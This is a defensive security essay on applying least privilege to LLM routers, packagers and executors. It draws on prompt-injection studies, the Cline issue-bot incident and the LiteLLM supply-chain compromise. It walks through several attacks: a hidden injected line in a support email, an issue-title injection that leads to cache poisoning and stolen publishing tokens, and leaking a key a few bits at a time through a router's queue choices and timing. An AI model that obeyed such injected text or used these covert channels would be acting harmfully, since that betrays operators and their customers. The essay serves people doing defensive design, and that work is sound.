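# Least privilege for AI components that route or package tasks

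## What routers, packagers and executors do, and what least privilege asks of them

Least privilege is the computer security principle that each component of a system should get only the permissions its job needs, so that an error or a break-in does limited damage. Systems built from large language models often divide a task between several components, some of which carry out nothing themselves. A router decides which queue, agent, tool or model receives a task. A packager turns a request into a task description, with arguments and attachments, for a separate executor, which holds the tools and acts on the description.

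Routers and packagers only read and write, so they can work with almost no permissions, and an attacker who takes one over gains little to use directly. However, a component's reach can be much wider than its permissions, which cover only the operations it may perform itself, because its reach includes whatever others do based on its output.

### One email through a support desk

A retailer's support desk might run on three models. The router reads each email and assigns it to one of eight queues, such as billing, returns or a general queue for everything else. The packager reads the same email and writes a work order with three fields: a customer number, an action type and a free-text description. The executor reads the work order and has two tools, one that issues refunds and one that reads and changes the customer database.

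A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a coffee grinder and asks for one payment back. The router outputs "billing". The packager writes her customer number, the action type "refund", and the description "Charged twice for one order, refund the duplicate payment of €79". The executor looks her up, finds the two payments, and calls the refund tool for one of them.

Now suppose the email ends with a line of white text on a white background, written as if by the shop's finance team, with an instruction to refund everything the customer bought in the past year. If the router obeys, the worst it can do is name the wrong queue, because it can only output a queue name. If the packager obeys, it writes a work order for a year of refunds, and the outcome depends on what the executor does with it. If a single model had read the email, held the refund tool and obeyed, it would already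 have issued the refunds.

Under least privilege, each component gets only the access its job requires. The router needs the text of one email and a way to return a queue name. It doesn't need the database, the web or the mailbox's send function. The packager needs the email and perhaps a lookup that turns a sender's address into a customer number, but no refund tool and no write access to anything except the work order. The executor needs its tools, but once the work order names a customer, it probably doesn't need to be able to open other customers' records.

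### The principle in its original form

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still showed the page with its eight design principles to computer security students at the University of California, San Diego. Under the principle, every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first benefit Saltzer and Schroeder named was limiting the damage from accident or error, so the principle is useful even without an attacker. For example, if a router can only file email, the most it can do with a message it misreads is misfile it. They added that having fewer privileged programs leaves fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse.

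Two other principles matter as much for the support desk. The first, complete mediation, requires the system to check authority for every access to every object and to identify reliably where each request came from. It also requires designers to be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. If the shop freezes a customer's account at noon, the refund tool must not rely on an approval it stored at eleven.

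The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a system lists the actions a packager may request, it will eventually reject a legitimate request, and somebody will complain. If it lists forbidden actions instead, it will eventually allow something that nobody thought to forbid, and normal use won't reveal the gap.

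### Privilege separation in older software

Programmers knew how to build such a division long before language models existed. OpenSSH is a free implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Its server reads whatever strangers on the internet send it, and it needs the machine's highest privileges for a few operations. In early versions, the process that handled a connection kept those privileges throughout, so a bug in almost any part of it could give an intruder control of the whole computer. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) described how to split that process.

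For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child process. The child switches to an otherwise unused user identity and confines itself to an empty directory in which it cannot create files. Only then does it begin to read from the network. When it needs an operation it isn't permitted to perform, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor keeps a table of valid requests, which changes as the login proceeds. Some requests are valid only once, and any request outside the table makes the monitor shut down. The interface is deliberately narrow, so the child can request a signature made with the server's private key but cannot request the key itself.

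After the split, about two thirds of the source lines, including libraries, ran without privileges. The split required changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. Provos and colleagues then reviewed known flaws in OpenSSH and found that the new design would have contained them. One flaw was in zlib, a compression library from another project, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. OpenSSH's developers later made privilege separation mandatory.

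An intruder who controls the child can still do harm. They can open connections on the local network and exploit machines that trust the child's address, or send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of triggering a bug in it. The support desk has similar problems. Its router and packager correspond to the child because they read what strangers send, and its executor corresponds to the monitor.

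The comparison fails at the interface. OpenSSH's monitor is around 900 lines of ordinary code that checks fixed-format requests against a table. The packager's work order contains a free-text field, and if the executor is itself a model, the text describing the task can also do harm by persuading it.

### Prompt injection

An intruder needs a programming error to take over OpenSSH's child process, but a language model can go wrong without one. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows even though the text's author has no right to instruct it. The white line in the email is an indirect injection, because its author has no access to the support desk and only writes something that the desk will later read.

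In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison between the two attacks is tempting but misleading. SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text separately from the command so that the database engine never runs it. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the operator's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider leaving language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

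Experiments support this pessimism. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition of more than 500 people, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2% of the time, but adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. They also tested four detectors that screen text for injections, and attacks succeeded 71% of the time against even the most resistant one.

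Models have become harder to fool since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took the intended action and its final answer to the user showed no trace of the manipulation. The participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as a forecast of real-world attacks.

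Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who can send as many emails as he likes may well succeed eventually. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but successes in the competition grew roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from that competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stronger automated attacker, a group of cooperating agents that share notes on what has worked. It could still reliably mislead models that had looked robust, and every target model became less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

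The injected goals in these tests were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, and the Gemini models ran without the protections that Google places outside the model. Both choices may limit how far the result generalizes. A model that follows a harmless injected request might still refuse a plainly destructive one. That would do little to protect the support desk, because a refund is a routine action and the call itself doesn't look malicious.

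A packager has no tools to misuse, but it can still write what an attacker wants. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) studies a similar case, in which models produce compliance documents from source material where an attacker has planted text. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against the weakest of five models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 10.7% against the strongest, Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted every blunt attempt to override its instructions, so its failures came from other kinds of planted text.

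An operator also can't count on the model to flag an attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections against agents, an average of 19.6% of undefended runs were compromised, while no model refused more than 1% of the time. A designer therefore does better to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to work out in advance what it could do.

### Three kinds of compromise

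A component is compromised when its output serves someone other than its operator. Injected text is the best-studied cause. An attacker who injects text can steer the model's output and do whatever the surrounding system lets that output do. Through the router, the attacker can choose among eight queues. Through the packager, they can set the contents of three fields, and through the executor, they can use the refund and database tools. They do not gain passwords or keys that the surrounding software holds and never shows to the model. Their control normally lasts as long as the injected text stays in the model's input, which is one email for a router that starts afresh with each email.

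The model itself may also be the problem. Someone may have tampered with its weights or training data, or training may have given it aims its operator never intended, in which case there may be no outside attacker. The same permissions are at stake as under injection, because a model acts on the world only through its output. But a flawed model can misbehave on any email, or only on emails with a certain feature, and screening the incoming text does not help because the text may be harmless. If the retailer uses the same model as router, packager and executor, all three share the flaw. Their permissions remain separate, but the executor can no longer serve as an independent check on the packager.

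An attacker who tampers with the software around a model can do more than the model's own tools allow. Each model runs inside a program that fetches its input, calls it, and passes on its answer. Provos and colleagues assumed that an adversary who controls a process can make any system call open to that process, and the same assumption fits here. The router's model can only name a queue, but the program around it may hold the password to the shared mailbox, a key for the model provider, and an open connection to the internet. An attacker who controls that program can use all of these and skip any check the program was supposed to make on the model's answer.

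The same danger arises in an API router, which is ordinary software, rather than a model, that relays traffic between agents and model providers. Someone who controls the router can rewrite a model's answers before they reach the agent, and so can use the permissions of every component whose traffic it relays.

A permissions inventory that lists only the model's tools therefore covers the first two kinds of compromise but not the third. To cover the third, the designer has to include every file, credential and network connection that the whole process can use.

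### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

Suppose the retailer wants no automatic refund above €100. It can write this limit into the executor's prompt, or it can have the refund tool reject larger amounts. Both give the same result when the customer is honest and the model behaves well. But a limit in the prompt is only part of the model's input, and everything else the model reads, including the attacker's email, can also affect its output. The tool's check runs after the model has finished and compares the requested amount with €100, so the wording of the email can't change that comparison.

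Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of limit on a narrower task. They put three secrets into a model's prompt, and an automated attacker made ten attempts a round to extract them, for up to 500 rounds, refining whatever had partly worked. Rules such as a ban on revealing credentials failed in round 49. The most durable single defence that relied on the model was to repeat the security rules at the start and end of the prompt, and it lasted until round 277. A filter in ordinary code, which blocked any response containing text from the prompt, let no secrets through in 500 rounds, and repeated runs gave the same result.

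This evidence deserves somewhat less weight because six of the seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the main experiments ran with the model's built-in safety filters off. The scoring also favoured the code because it checked for each secret as a literal string, much as the filter did. A secret spelled backwards would have passed the filter and counted as no leak. The prompt-based defences also had some value. When Deep and colleagues used every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks drew out fragments, but none obtained a whole secret.

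Practitioners' advice has moved in the same direction. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. They say the most critical pattern for securing agents is to refuse tool calls by default and have a policy engine evaluate every call. This pattern applies the principles of fail-safe defaults and complete mediation.

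Where the code runs also matters. An attacker who tampers with the packager's program can remove a refund cap inside it, but a cap in the payment service, which runs under a separate account, stays in force. Code also enforces only the rules someone has written. A limit of €100 per refund blocks a single refund of €900 but allows nine refunds of €100, unless another rule limits the total.

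## How far a compromised component can reach

To estimate a component's blast radius, the damage an attacker could do through it, a designer has to trace the component's output to the people or components that act on it, and then trace what they produce. The component's list of permissions is a poor guide to that damage.

### Permission and authority

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), is about combining programs that may be hostile to one another. It distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority, which is Miller's term for reach.

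Miller's example involves two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file that lists a Unix computer's user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob only has permission to send messages to Alice, but she writes whatever text he sends. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file, although a table of permissions would show no link between Bob and the file. His authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions. If her programmer made her reject most of Bob's requests, his authority would shrink without any change in permissions.

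Reading works the same way. In *Permity*, Nicol (2026) suggested to a mailing list on access control that a single word could cover both ideas. Another member, Alan Karp, replied with the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that holds a home page, but the server shows its contents to anyone who requests the page. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets.

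In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least privilege" asks for least permission or least authority, which they considered enormously different. Giving a router almost no permissions is easy, but limiting its authority takes more work because the designer has to know what every other component does with the router's output.

### The confused deputy

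*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records.

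One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy, a component that is induced to use its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it. Its programmers intended it to use the licence for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which applied to a given request.

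Checking file names would not have solved this. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked people who were entitled to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. But some programs soon needed more than two, and authority over things other than files required further mechanisms.

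Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and gives its holder permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it, so the compiler wouldn't need to check file names.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate both styles with two Unix programs that can copy a file. The program cp receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs access to every file its user might name. With cat, the user's command shell can open both files and pass the open files to the program. In practice cat also runs with all of the user's authority, but it doesn't need that authority to copy a file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused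 deputy attacks* that capability systems and ordinary access control systems are fundamentally different.

In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the software company Semgrep predicts that AI agents will make confused deputies more common and recommends capabilities as a defense. The support desk's executor, for example, has database permission covering every customer, and the work order identifies one customer by number. If an injected email makes the packager write another customer's number, the executor will open that customer's record with its own permission.

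In a capability design, ordinary code would identify the sender's account when the email arrives and give the executor a reference that opens only that account's record. The packager could no longer redirect the work to another customer. It could still request a refund that the sender doesn't deserve, because the capability limits which record the executor can change but doesn't check whether the change is justified.

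### Drawing the reach graph

To work out a component's reach, a designer can list every component, file, queue, cache, credential and person in the system. The designer draws an arrow from each component to everything it can write to, and from each of those things to whatever acts on it. The designer also draws an arrow from each component to every credential it can read, and from each credential to everything it unlocks. Starting at one component, the designer then follows the arrows, marking each item they lead to, until nothing new turns up.

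Let S₀ contain only the compromised component, and let Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ plus every item that an arrow from a member of Sₙ points to. The component's reach is the set at which this sequence stops growing. In a system of k items, this takes at most k − 1 rounds, so a designer can work out the reach on paper for a small system.

These arrows show what a component can change or use. To find out who could learn a secret, the designer instead traces the secret through everything that reads it to anything an outsider can see. This would have exposed the mistake in Karp's example, because the file's contents could pass through the web server to the public.

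Suppose the support desk's packager starts work whenever an email reaches a queue, and an attacker has taken over the router's whole program, not just its model. The router runs on a build service that the retailer also uses each night to build and publish its shopping app. The packager and the executor run elsewhere.

In the first version of this system, the router and the nightly job share nothing. In the second, they share a cache, where jobs store downloaded software libraries for later jobs to reuse. The nightly job runs libraries from the cache and holds the key for publishing the app.

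| Program the attacker controls | Reach without the shared cache | Added by the shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| Router | queue label, packager, work order, executor, refunds, customer records | cache, nightly job, publishing key, shopping app, customers' phones |
| Packager | work order, executor, refunds, customer records | nothing |
| Executor | refunds, customer records | nothing |

Although the router has the fewest permissions that matter to the support desk, the shared cache gives it the widest reach. An attacker who has copied the publishing key can still publish after the retailer has repaired the router and emptied the cache.

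The table is pessimistic because it counts every arrow as usable, whatever the component at the far end does with its input. Miller calls this a topology-only bound on authority. Let EA be the authority that a program can eventually obtain, TA the topology-only bound, and BA a bound that also considers how some of the components behave. Then:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Miller regards eventual authority (EA) as intractable to compute, because it depends on what every program involved will do. The topology-only bound on authority (TA) is easy to compute, and anything missing from TA is also missing from EA. If the graph is complete and shows no path from the packager to the shopping app, a designer can rely on that result. A path that appears may be a false alarm. Checking permissions alone doesn't give the same assurance, because it overlooks indirect access.

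Knowing how the receiving component behaves can rule out some of the false alarms. If ordinary code accepts only the eight queue names, a compromised router can misfile an email but cannot write any part of the work order, so it cannot set the amount of a refund. This doesn't help with the cache, because the nightly job runs whatever library code it loads. It also helps little where the receiving component is a language model, because a designer can't count on the model to follow an instruction to be careful.

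The method suits systems in which components can gain new access only through access that already exists, which Miller and Shapiro sum up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". They leave out covert channels, such as messages hidden in the timing of events. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later proposed formal definitions for Miller's terms and bounds in *Permission and Authority Revisited*. In everyday systems, the more likely failure is that an arrow is missing from the diagram, and shared storage is easy to overlook.

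### Cline's issue-triage bot

Cline is an open-source coding assistant developed on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a bot, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to respond to new issues, the bug reports and requests that users post there. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the bot by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the model's prompt.

According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the bot's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. But it also had a shell, a tool that runs any command on the machine hosting the job. A shell removes most of the difference between injecting text into a model and taking over the software around it, because a model that obeys the text can run whatever program the attacker supplies.

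The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, worked out where this could lead. GitHub runs a project's automated jobs, which it calls workflows, on temporary machines, and it provides a cache for files that later runs can reuse. The triage workflow could read and write the same cache as Cline's nightly release workflow, even though nothing in its own configuration mentioned caching. Khan's chain had four steps:

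1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that tells the model to install a package. The package contains the attacker's code, which gains control of the triage job and of the one secret directly exposed there, a key for Anthropic's models.
2. The code fills the cache with junk. The bot had no permission to delete cache entries, and no workflow can overwrite them, but since November 2025 GitHub had discarded the least recently used entries as soon as a cache exceeded 10 GB. The attacker gains the use of the names under which the release workflow looks for its libraries.
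3. The code stores altered libraries under those names. The attacker now has a way into a workflow that the bot had no permission to change.
4. The nightly release workflow starts, loads the altered libraries and runs them. The attacker gains the tokens for publishing Cline to the VS Code Marketplace, OpenVSX and npm, three services from which developers install software.

An attacker who stole the tokens for Cline's nightly test builds could have sent a malicious update to ordinary users. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tied each token to a publisher rather than a single product, and Cline published its test and ordinary versions under one identity. On npm, the token applied to one package, which Cline used for both kinds of release. Cline had recently announced five million installs, so an attack that began with a bot answering bug reports could have reached a very large number of developers'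 computers.

Khan demonstrated only the first step. He ran it on a copy of the repository with his own Anthropic key, and the model executed the supplied code in every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 had been the hardest model to mislead in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, but an average success rate does little to predict whether one well-chosen injection will work. Khan wrote his as a request to install a helper tool before continuing the triage, which could pass for part of the job. He described the remaining steps without running them against Cline, though he had used the same cache technique in reports to other projects. Rizwan's account describes the same route from the bot to the publishing secrets.

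Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach the company. After he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. Someone else may have got in by then. Khan had noticed failures in the nightly workflows between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces of his own cache-poisoning tool, although he couldn't tell how the intruder had entered. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told him they held working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and revoked the old ones.

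Staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They then checked a management page on npm, which showed no active tokens, but the page didn't display the exposed one. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program that Rizwan describes as legitimate. The release remained available for about eight hours.

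SafeDep points out in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Khan's chain is the obvious candidate, but the 17 February release proves only that a stranger held a working token, not that an injected issue title led to the theft.

Rizwan also reports that Cline's audit found no unauthorised changes to the source code, and that the triage job had no permission to make any. The version of Cline for JetBrains editors had its own repository and publishing credentials, so the chain could not have reached them.

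### The malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is an API router, or gateway, that lets an organisation send requests to several model providers in one format. It selects a provider, attaches that provider's key and forwards the request. The gateway therefore needs every provider's key so that individual applications don't have to hold them. Future AGI, a vendor in the same field, describes LiteLLM as the one package that by design has access to every model key in an organisation.

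On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. The added code tried to collect far more than the keys for language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists its targets as environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running server software. The code sent what it collected to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

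In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say they believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated build, and a compromised version copied the project's publishing credentials. A scanner reads code and reports problems, so it needs as little permission as a router does.

Dholakia and Jaff name three conditions that contributed. All the build steps shared one environment, so a compromised step could reach credentials meant for other steps. The publishing credentials were permanent and stored in environment variables, where the scanner, Trivy, could read them. The build also didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, which let the compromised version in. On a reach graph, the path runs from the scanner to the publishing credentials, then to PyPI, and then to the credentials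 of everyone who installed the published package.

LiteLLM says the attack did not affect organisations that ran its official container image, used its hosted service, installed from the source code on GitHub or stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier. The image used fixed versions of its dependencies and did not draw on the malicious packages. An organisation could therefore run a gateway with all its providers' keys and lose none of them. A programmer who had never chosen LiteLLM could still lose everything on her laptop because another package had installed it.

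FutureSearch documented one such infection. A development tool on the affected machine started a package that depended on LiteLLM, and the machine downloaded the malicious version six minutes after its upload. The malware then started about 11,000 processes. A forced reboot interrupted its attempt to install itself permanently. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports that 2,337 packages on PyPI depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them accepted the malicious versions.

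Estimates of the damage vary with what people counted. Willison (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes before PyPI blocked the two versions. Automated builds can download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of victims.

Much larger figures followed in August 2026, which eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) attributes to two security companies. Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were dumps from automated build machines, with links to 2,488 business domains. CloudSEK estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The 434,000 figure is so close to Hudson Rock's file count that it is probably a count of files too, in which case the true number of pipelines is much lower.

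Corgea (2026), another security vendor, reports that StepSecurity counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations. The count covers 19 to 24 March, starting five days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. Some of those secrets may have leaked by another route, because TeamPCP, the group that claimed the attack, had compromised Trivy before LiteLLM. The estimates of the number of organisations are fairly close, at roughly 2,200 to 2,500, but they are not independent, since StepSecurity and others analysed the same disclosure.

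### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Both projects responded by removing connections between components. Cline withdrew its triage bots and stopped every workflow that handles publishing credentials from using the cache. LiteLLM began to split its build into four isolated environments, for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. A compromised scanner would then no longer run in the same environment as the publishing credentials.

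Isolation works best when each component also has an account and credentials that nothing else uses. Khan advised Cline to publish its nightly builds under a separate name and from a separate account, so that someone who stole the nightly token could not use it to reach ordinary users. A narrow scope is useful only if it follows the right boundary. Cline's npm token worked for a single package, but that package served both testers and the public.

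Credentials can also expire quickly. Cline has replaced its permanent npm tokens with short-lived ones, and LiteLLM has begun to do the same for PyPI. When a release job starts, the build service issues a signed statement that identifies the project and the workflow. The package index checks the signature and compares the statement with the publishers the project has registered. If they match, it issues a token that soon expires. The project has no permanent token to store, so a thief who copies the job's environment variables a day later won't find a working publishing token.

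Cline's exposed token still worked eight days after staff tried to revoke it. If it had expired within an hour, their mistake would not have mattered. Staff now test whether the old credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

Short-lived tokens do not stop an attacker who controls the release job while it runs, because the job can request a fresh token and the attacker's code can use it immediately. In Khan's attack chain, the altered libraries would run inside the release workflow, so a short-lived token would have prevented later misuse but not a malicious release that same night. Cline also needed to disconnect the cache from the release job.

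LiteLLM's experience also suggests that rebuilding a release pipeline doesn't guarantee its safety. Jensen and Wang report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that on 21 October the project's pipeline published another compromised version, this time to LiteLLM's container registries as well as PyPI. Users could no longer assume that the container route was safe.

### Proxies that attach credentials

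A component can also do its work without holding a credential. It sends its requests to a proxy, a separate program that checks the destination, attaches the right credential and forwards the request. An injected instruction therefore cannot make the model reveal the credential, and malware that searches the component's environment variables will not find it there. LiteLLM's gateway handles model providers' keys this way, and the same design would work for a database or a payment service.

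The proxy prevents a compromised component from copying the credential, but the component can still get the proxy to use it. A contributor to the forum thread *Confused Deputy* names two conditions that make Hardy's attack possible: the name of a resource does not carry the authority to access it, and the program uses its own permission implicitly. A simple credential proxy meets both conditions. The component supplies an address, which carries no authority, and the proxy adds its own credential because the address is on its list.

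Suppose the support desk's packager needs to turn a sender's email address into a customer number. The proxy attaches the database credential to any request addressed to the customer database. The credential also permits changes, because the executor's requests go through the same proxy. An attacker who takes over the packager's program sends a request to change the bank account on a customer's record. An inventory of the packager's permissions would show no database credential, but the proxy supplies one and the database accepts the change. Like Tymshare's compiler, the proxy uses its own authority to carry out a request from a program or user that lacks that authority.

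Injected text alone would give the attacker less reach, because the packager's model can act only through its lookup tool. The model could still look up the customer numbers of people unrelated to the email.

To narrow this gap, the retailer can have the proxy identify which component is calling and keep a separate credential for each, using one that permits only lookups for the packager's requests. The proxy can also check the operation and the record as well as the destination. In a stricter version, the closest to Hardy's remedy, ordinary code issues the packager a single-use reference to the sender's own record for each email, and the proxy accepts nothing else from the packager. The packager then cannot name another customer or turn a lookup into a change.

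A proxy also gathers credentials in one place, much as LiteLLM's gateway does. An attacker who takes over the proxy can use the combined permissions of every component behind it, so the reach graph needs an arrow from the proxy to everything its credentials unlock. If the retailer runs one proxy for the packager and another for the executor, a break-in at the packager's proxy gives access to customer lookups but not refunds. The retailer then has a second piece of security software to maintain and update.

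## Routers that can only choose from a fixed list

A router that can only name one of eight queues has limited power, provided that ordinary code enforces the list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the action-selector pattern. The developer lists the permitted actions in advance. The model reads a request and returns one entry, and code rejects any answer that isn't on the list. The program then carries out the chosen action without returning any of the results to the model. The paper compares the model to a "switch" statement, which selects one of several branches of a program according to a value.

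The router must not receive feedback from its actions because the results can contain an attacker's text. If the router could read old messages in a queue before choosing again, one planted message could influence where it sends later emails.

The pattern's inventors say it makes agents immune to prompt injection, but that depends on who writes the request. In their example of a file assistant, the user writes the request and the attacker controls only the files, which the model never reads. At the support desk, the email is both the request and the untrusted text, so an injection can still change the router's choice. Their design for finding invoices is closer to the support desk. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a real one.

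Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also allow actions with blanks for the model to fill in. The list stays finite if a blank takes one of ten values, but a free-text blank lets the model write things that nobody listed.

### An injected email at the router

Suppose the email about the coffee grinder contains a hidden line telling the router to file it under "returns". The model outputs "returns", the code finds that label on the list, and the email goes to the wrong team. If the line instead makes the model output "billing, refund approved by finance", the code finds no match and puts the email in the general queue.

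The attacker has changed one label on one email. The injection can't alter the email's text, because the mail system stores it and passes it on directly.

However, the router doesn't remove the white text about a year of refunds, so the packager still reads it, and the attacker has now influenced which packager that is. If the returns queue uses a cheaper model that is easier to mislead, misrouting the email could be the first step in an attack.

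The bound also fails if the router's program passes on more than the label. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the program attaches that reasoning to the ticket and the packager reads it, the router has a free-text output. The program should discard the reasoning or keep it in a log that no other model reads. The queue service should check the label too, in case an attacker has taken over the router's program.

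### How much information a choice can carry

A router with k destinations can convey at most log₂(k) bits per decision, because an observer can distinguish only k outcomes. With eight destinations, the limit is log₂(8) = 3 bits.

Suppose a developer has left a 128-bit key in the prompt of a router that sends each email to one of eight queues. An attacker sends a series of emails, each asking the router to choose the queue whose number matches the next three bits of the key. After n emails there are 8ⁿ possible sequences of queues, and the attacker needs at least 2¹²⁸ to tell all the possible keys apart. So 3n must be at least 128, and the attack takes at least 43 decisions.

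The attacker also has to see where each email went, perhaps from an automatic reply signed by the team that received it. If every reply looks the same, an outsider learns nothing from the labels. If the attacker can tell only whether the billing team replied, each email conveys at most one bit, so leaking the key takes at least 128 emails.

Small secrets are much easier to steal. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or just over 13 bits, so five emails could be enough to leak it. A single email could reveal whether a customer is on the shop's fraud list. Limiting the router's choices is therefore no reason to give it information it doesn't need.

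The calculation assumes that the attacker can observe only the label. If a compromised router can also control its response time, and the attacker can distinguish four different times, there are 8 × 4 = 32 outcomes. Each decision then conveys up to five bits, and leaking the key takes only 26 emails. Visible error messages and retry counts add more outcomes. The retailer can remove most of this extra capacity by releasing labels on a fixed schedule, putting invalid answers in the general queue without an error message, and never retrying.

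Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes the general problem of preventing a program from leaking its caller's data to anyone else. Blocking the program's files and messages isn't enough, because it can also signal through covert channels, which aren't intended for communication, such as its effect on the computer's load.

### Models that return only listed options

The first commercial model built for this kind of choice was Jev, which the company TypeSafe released on 15 September 2026. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the caller of such a model supplies content and a question with a finite set of options, and the model returns a probability for each option and no free text. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives an example much like the support desk, in which a customer reports that an app crashes on startup. Jev assigns a probability of 0.03 to the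 billing team, 0.95 to the technical team and 0.02 to the delivery team. According to *DICE* (2026), OpenAI's Decisions API also returns typed answers for routing.

A model that chooses from a fixed list can't invent a new queue, but its probabilities carry more information than its choice. A choice among three queues conveys at most 1.6 bits. Three probabilities that are multiples of 0.01 and add up to 1 have 5,151 possible combinations, which can convey more than 12 bits. A tampered model could hide data in these probabilities, so the retailer should pass on only the name of the chosen queue.

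Jev resists ordinary injections well. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) turned 510 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections against agents that use tools, into choices for Jev. The malicious text shifted Jev's probabilities but rarely changed its choice. When Wu and Lim used Jev's scores to refine their attacks, the success rate on fresh calls rose only from 1.8% to 3.5%.

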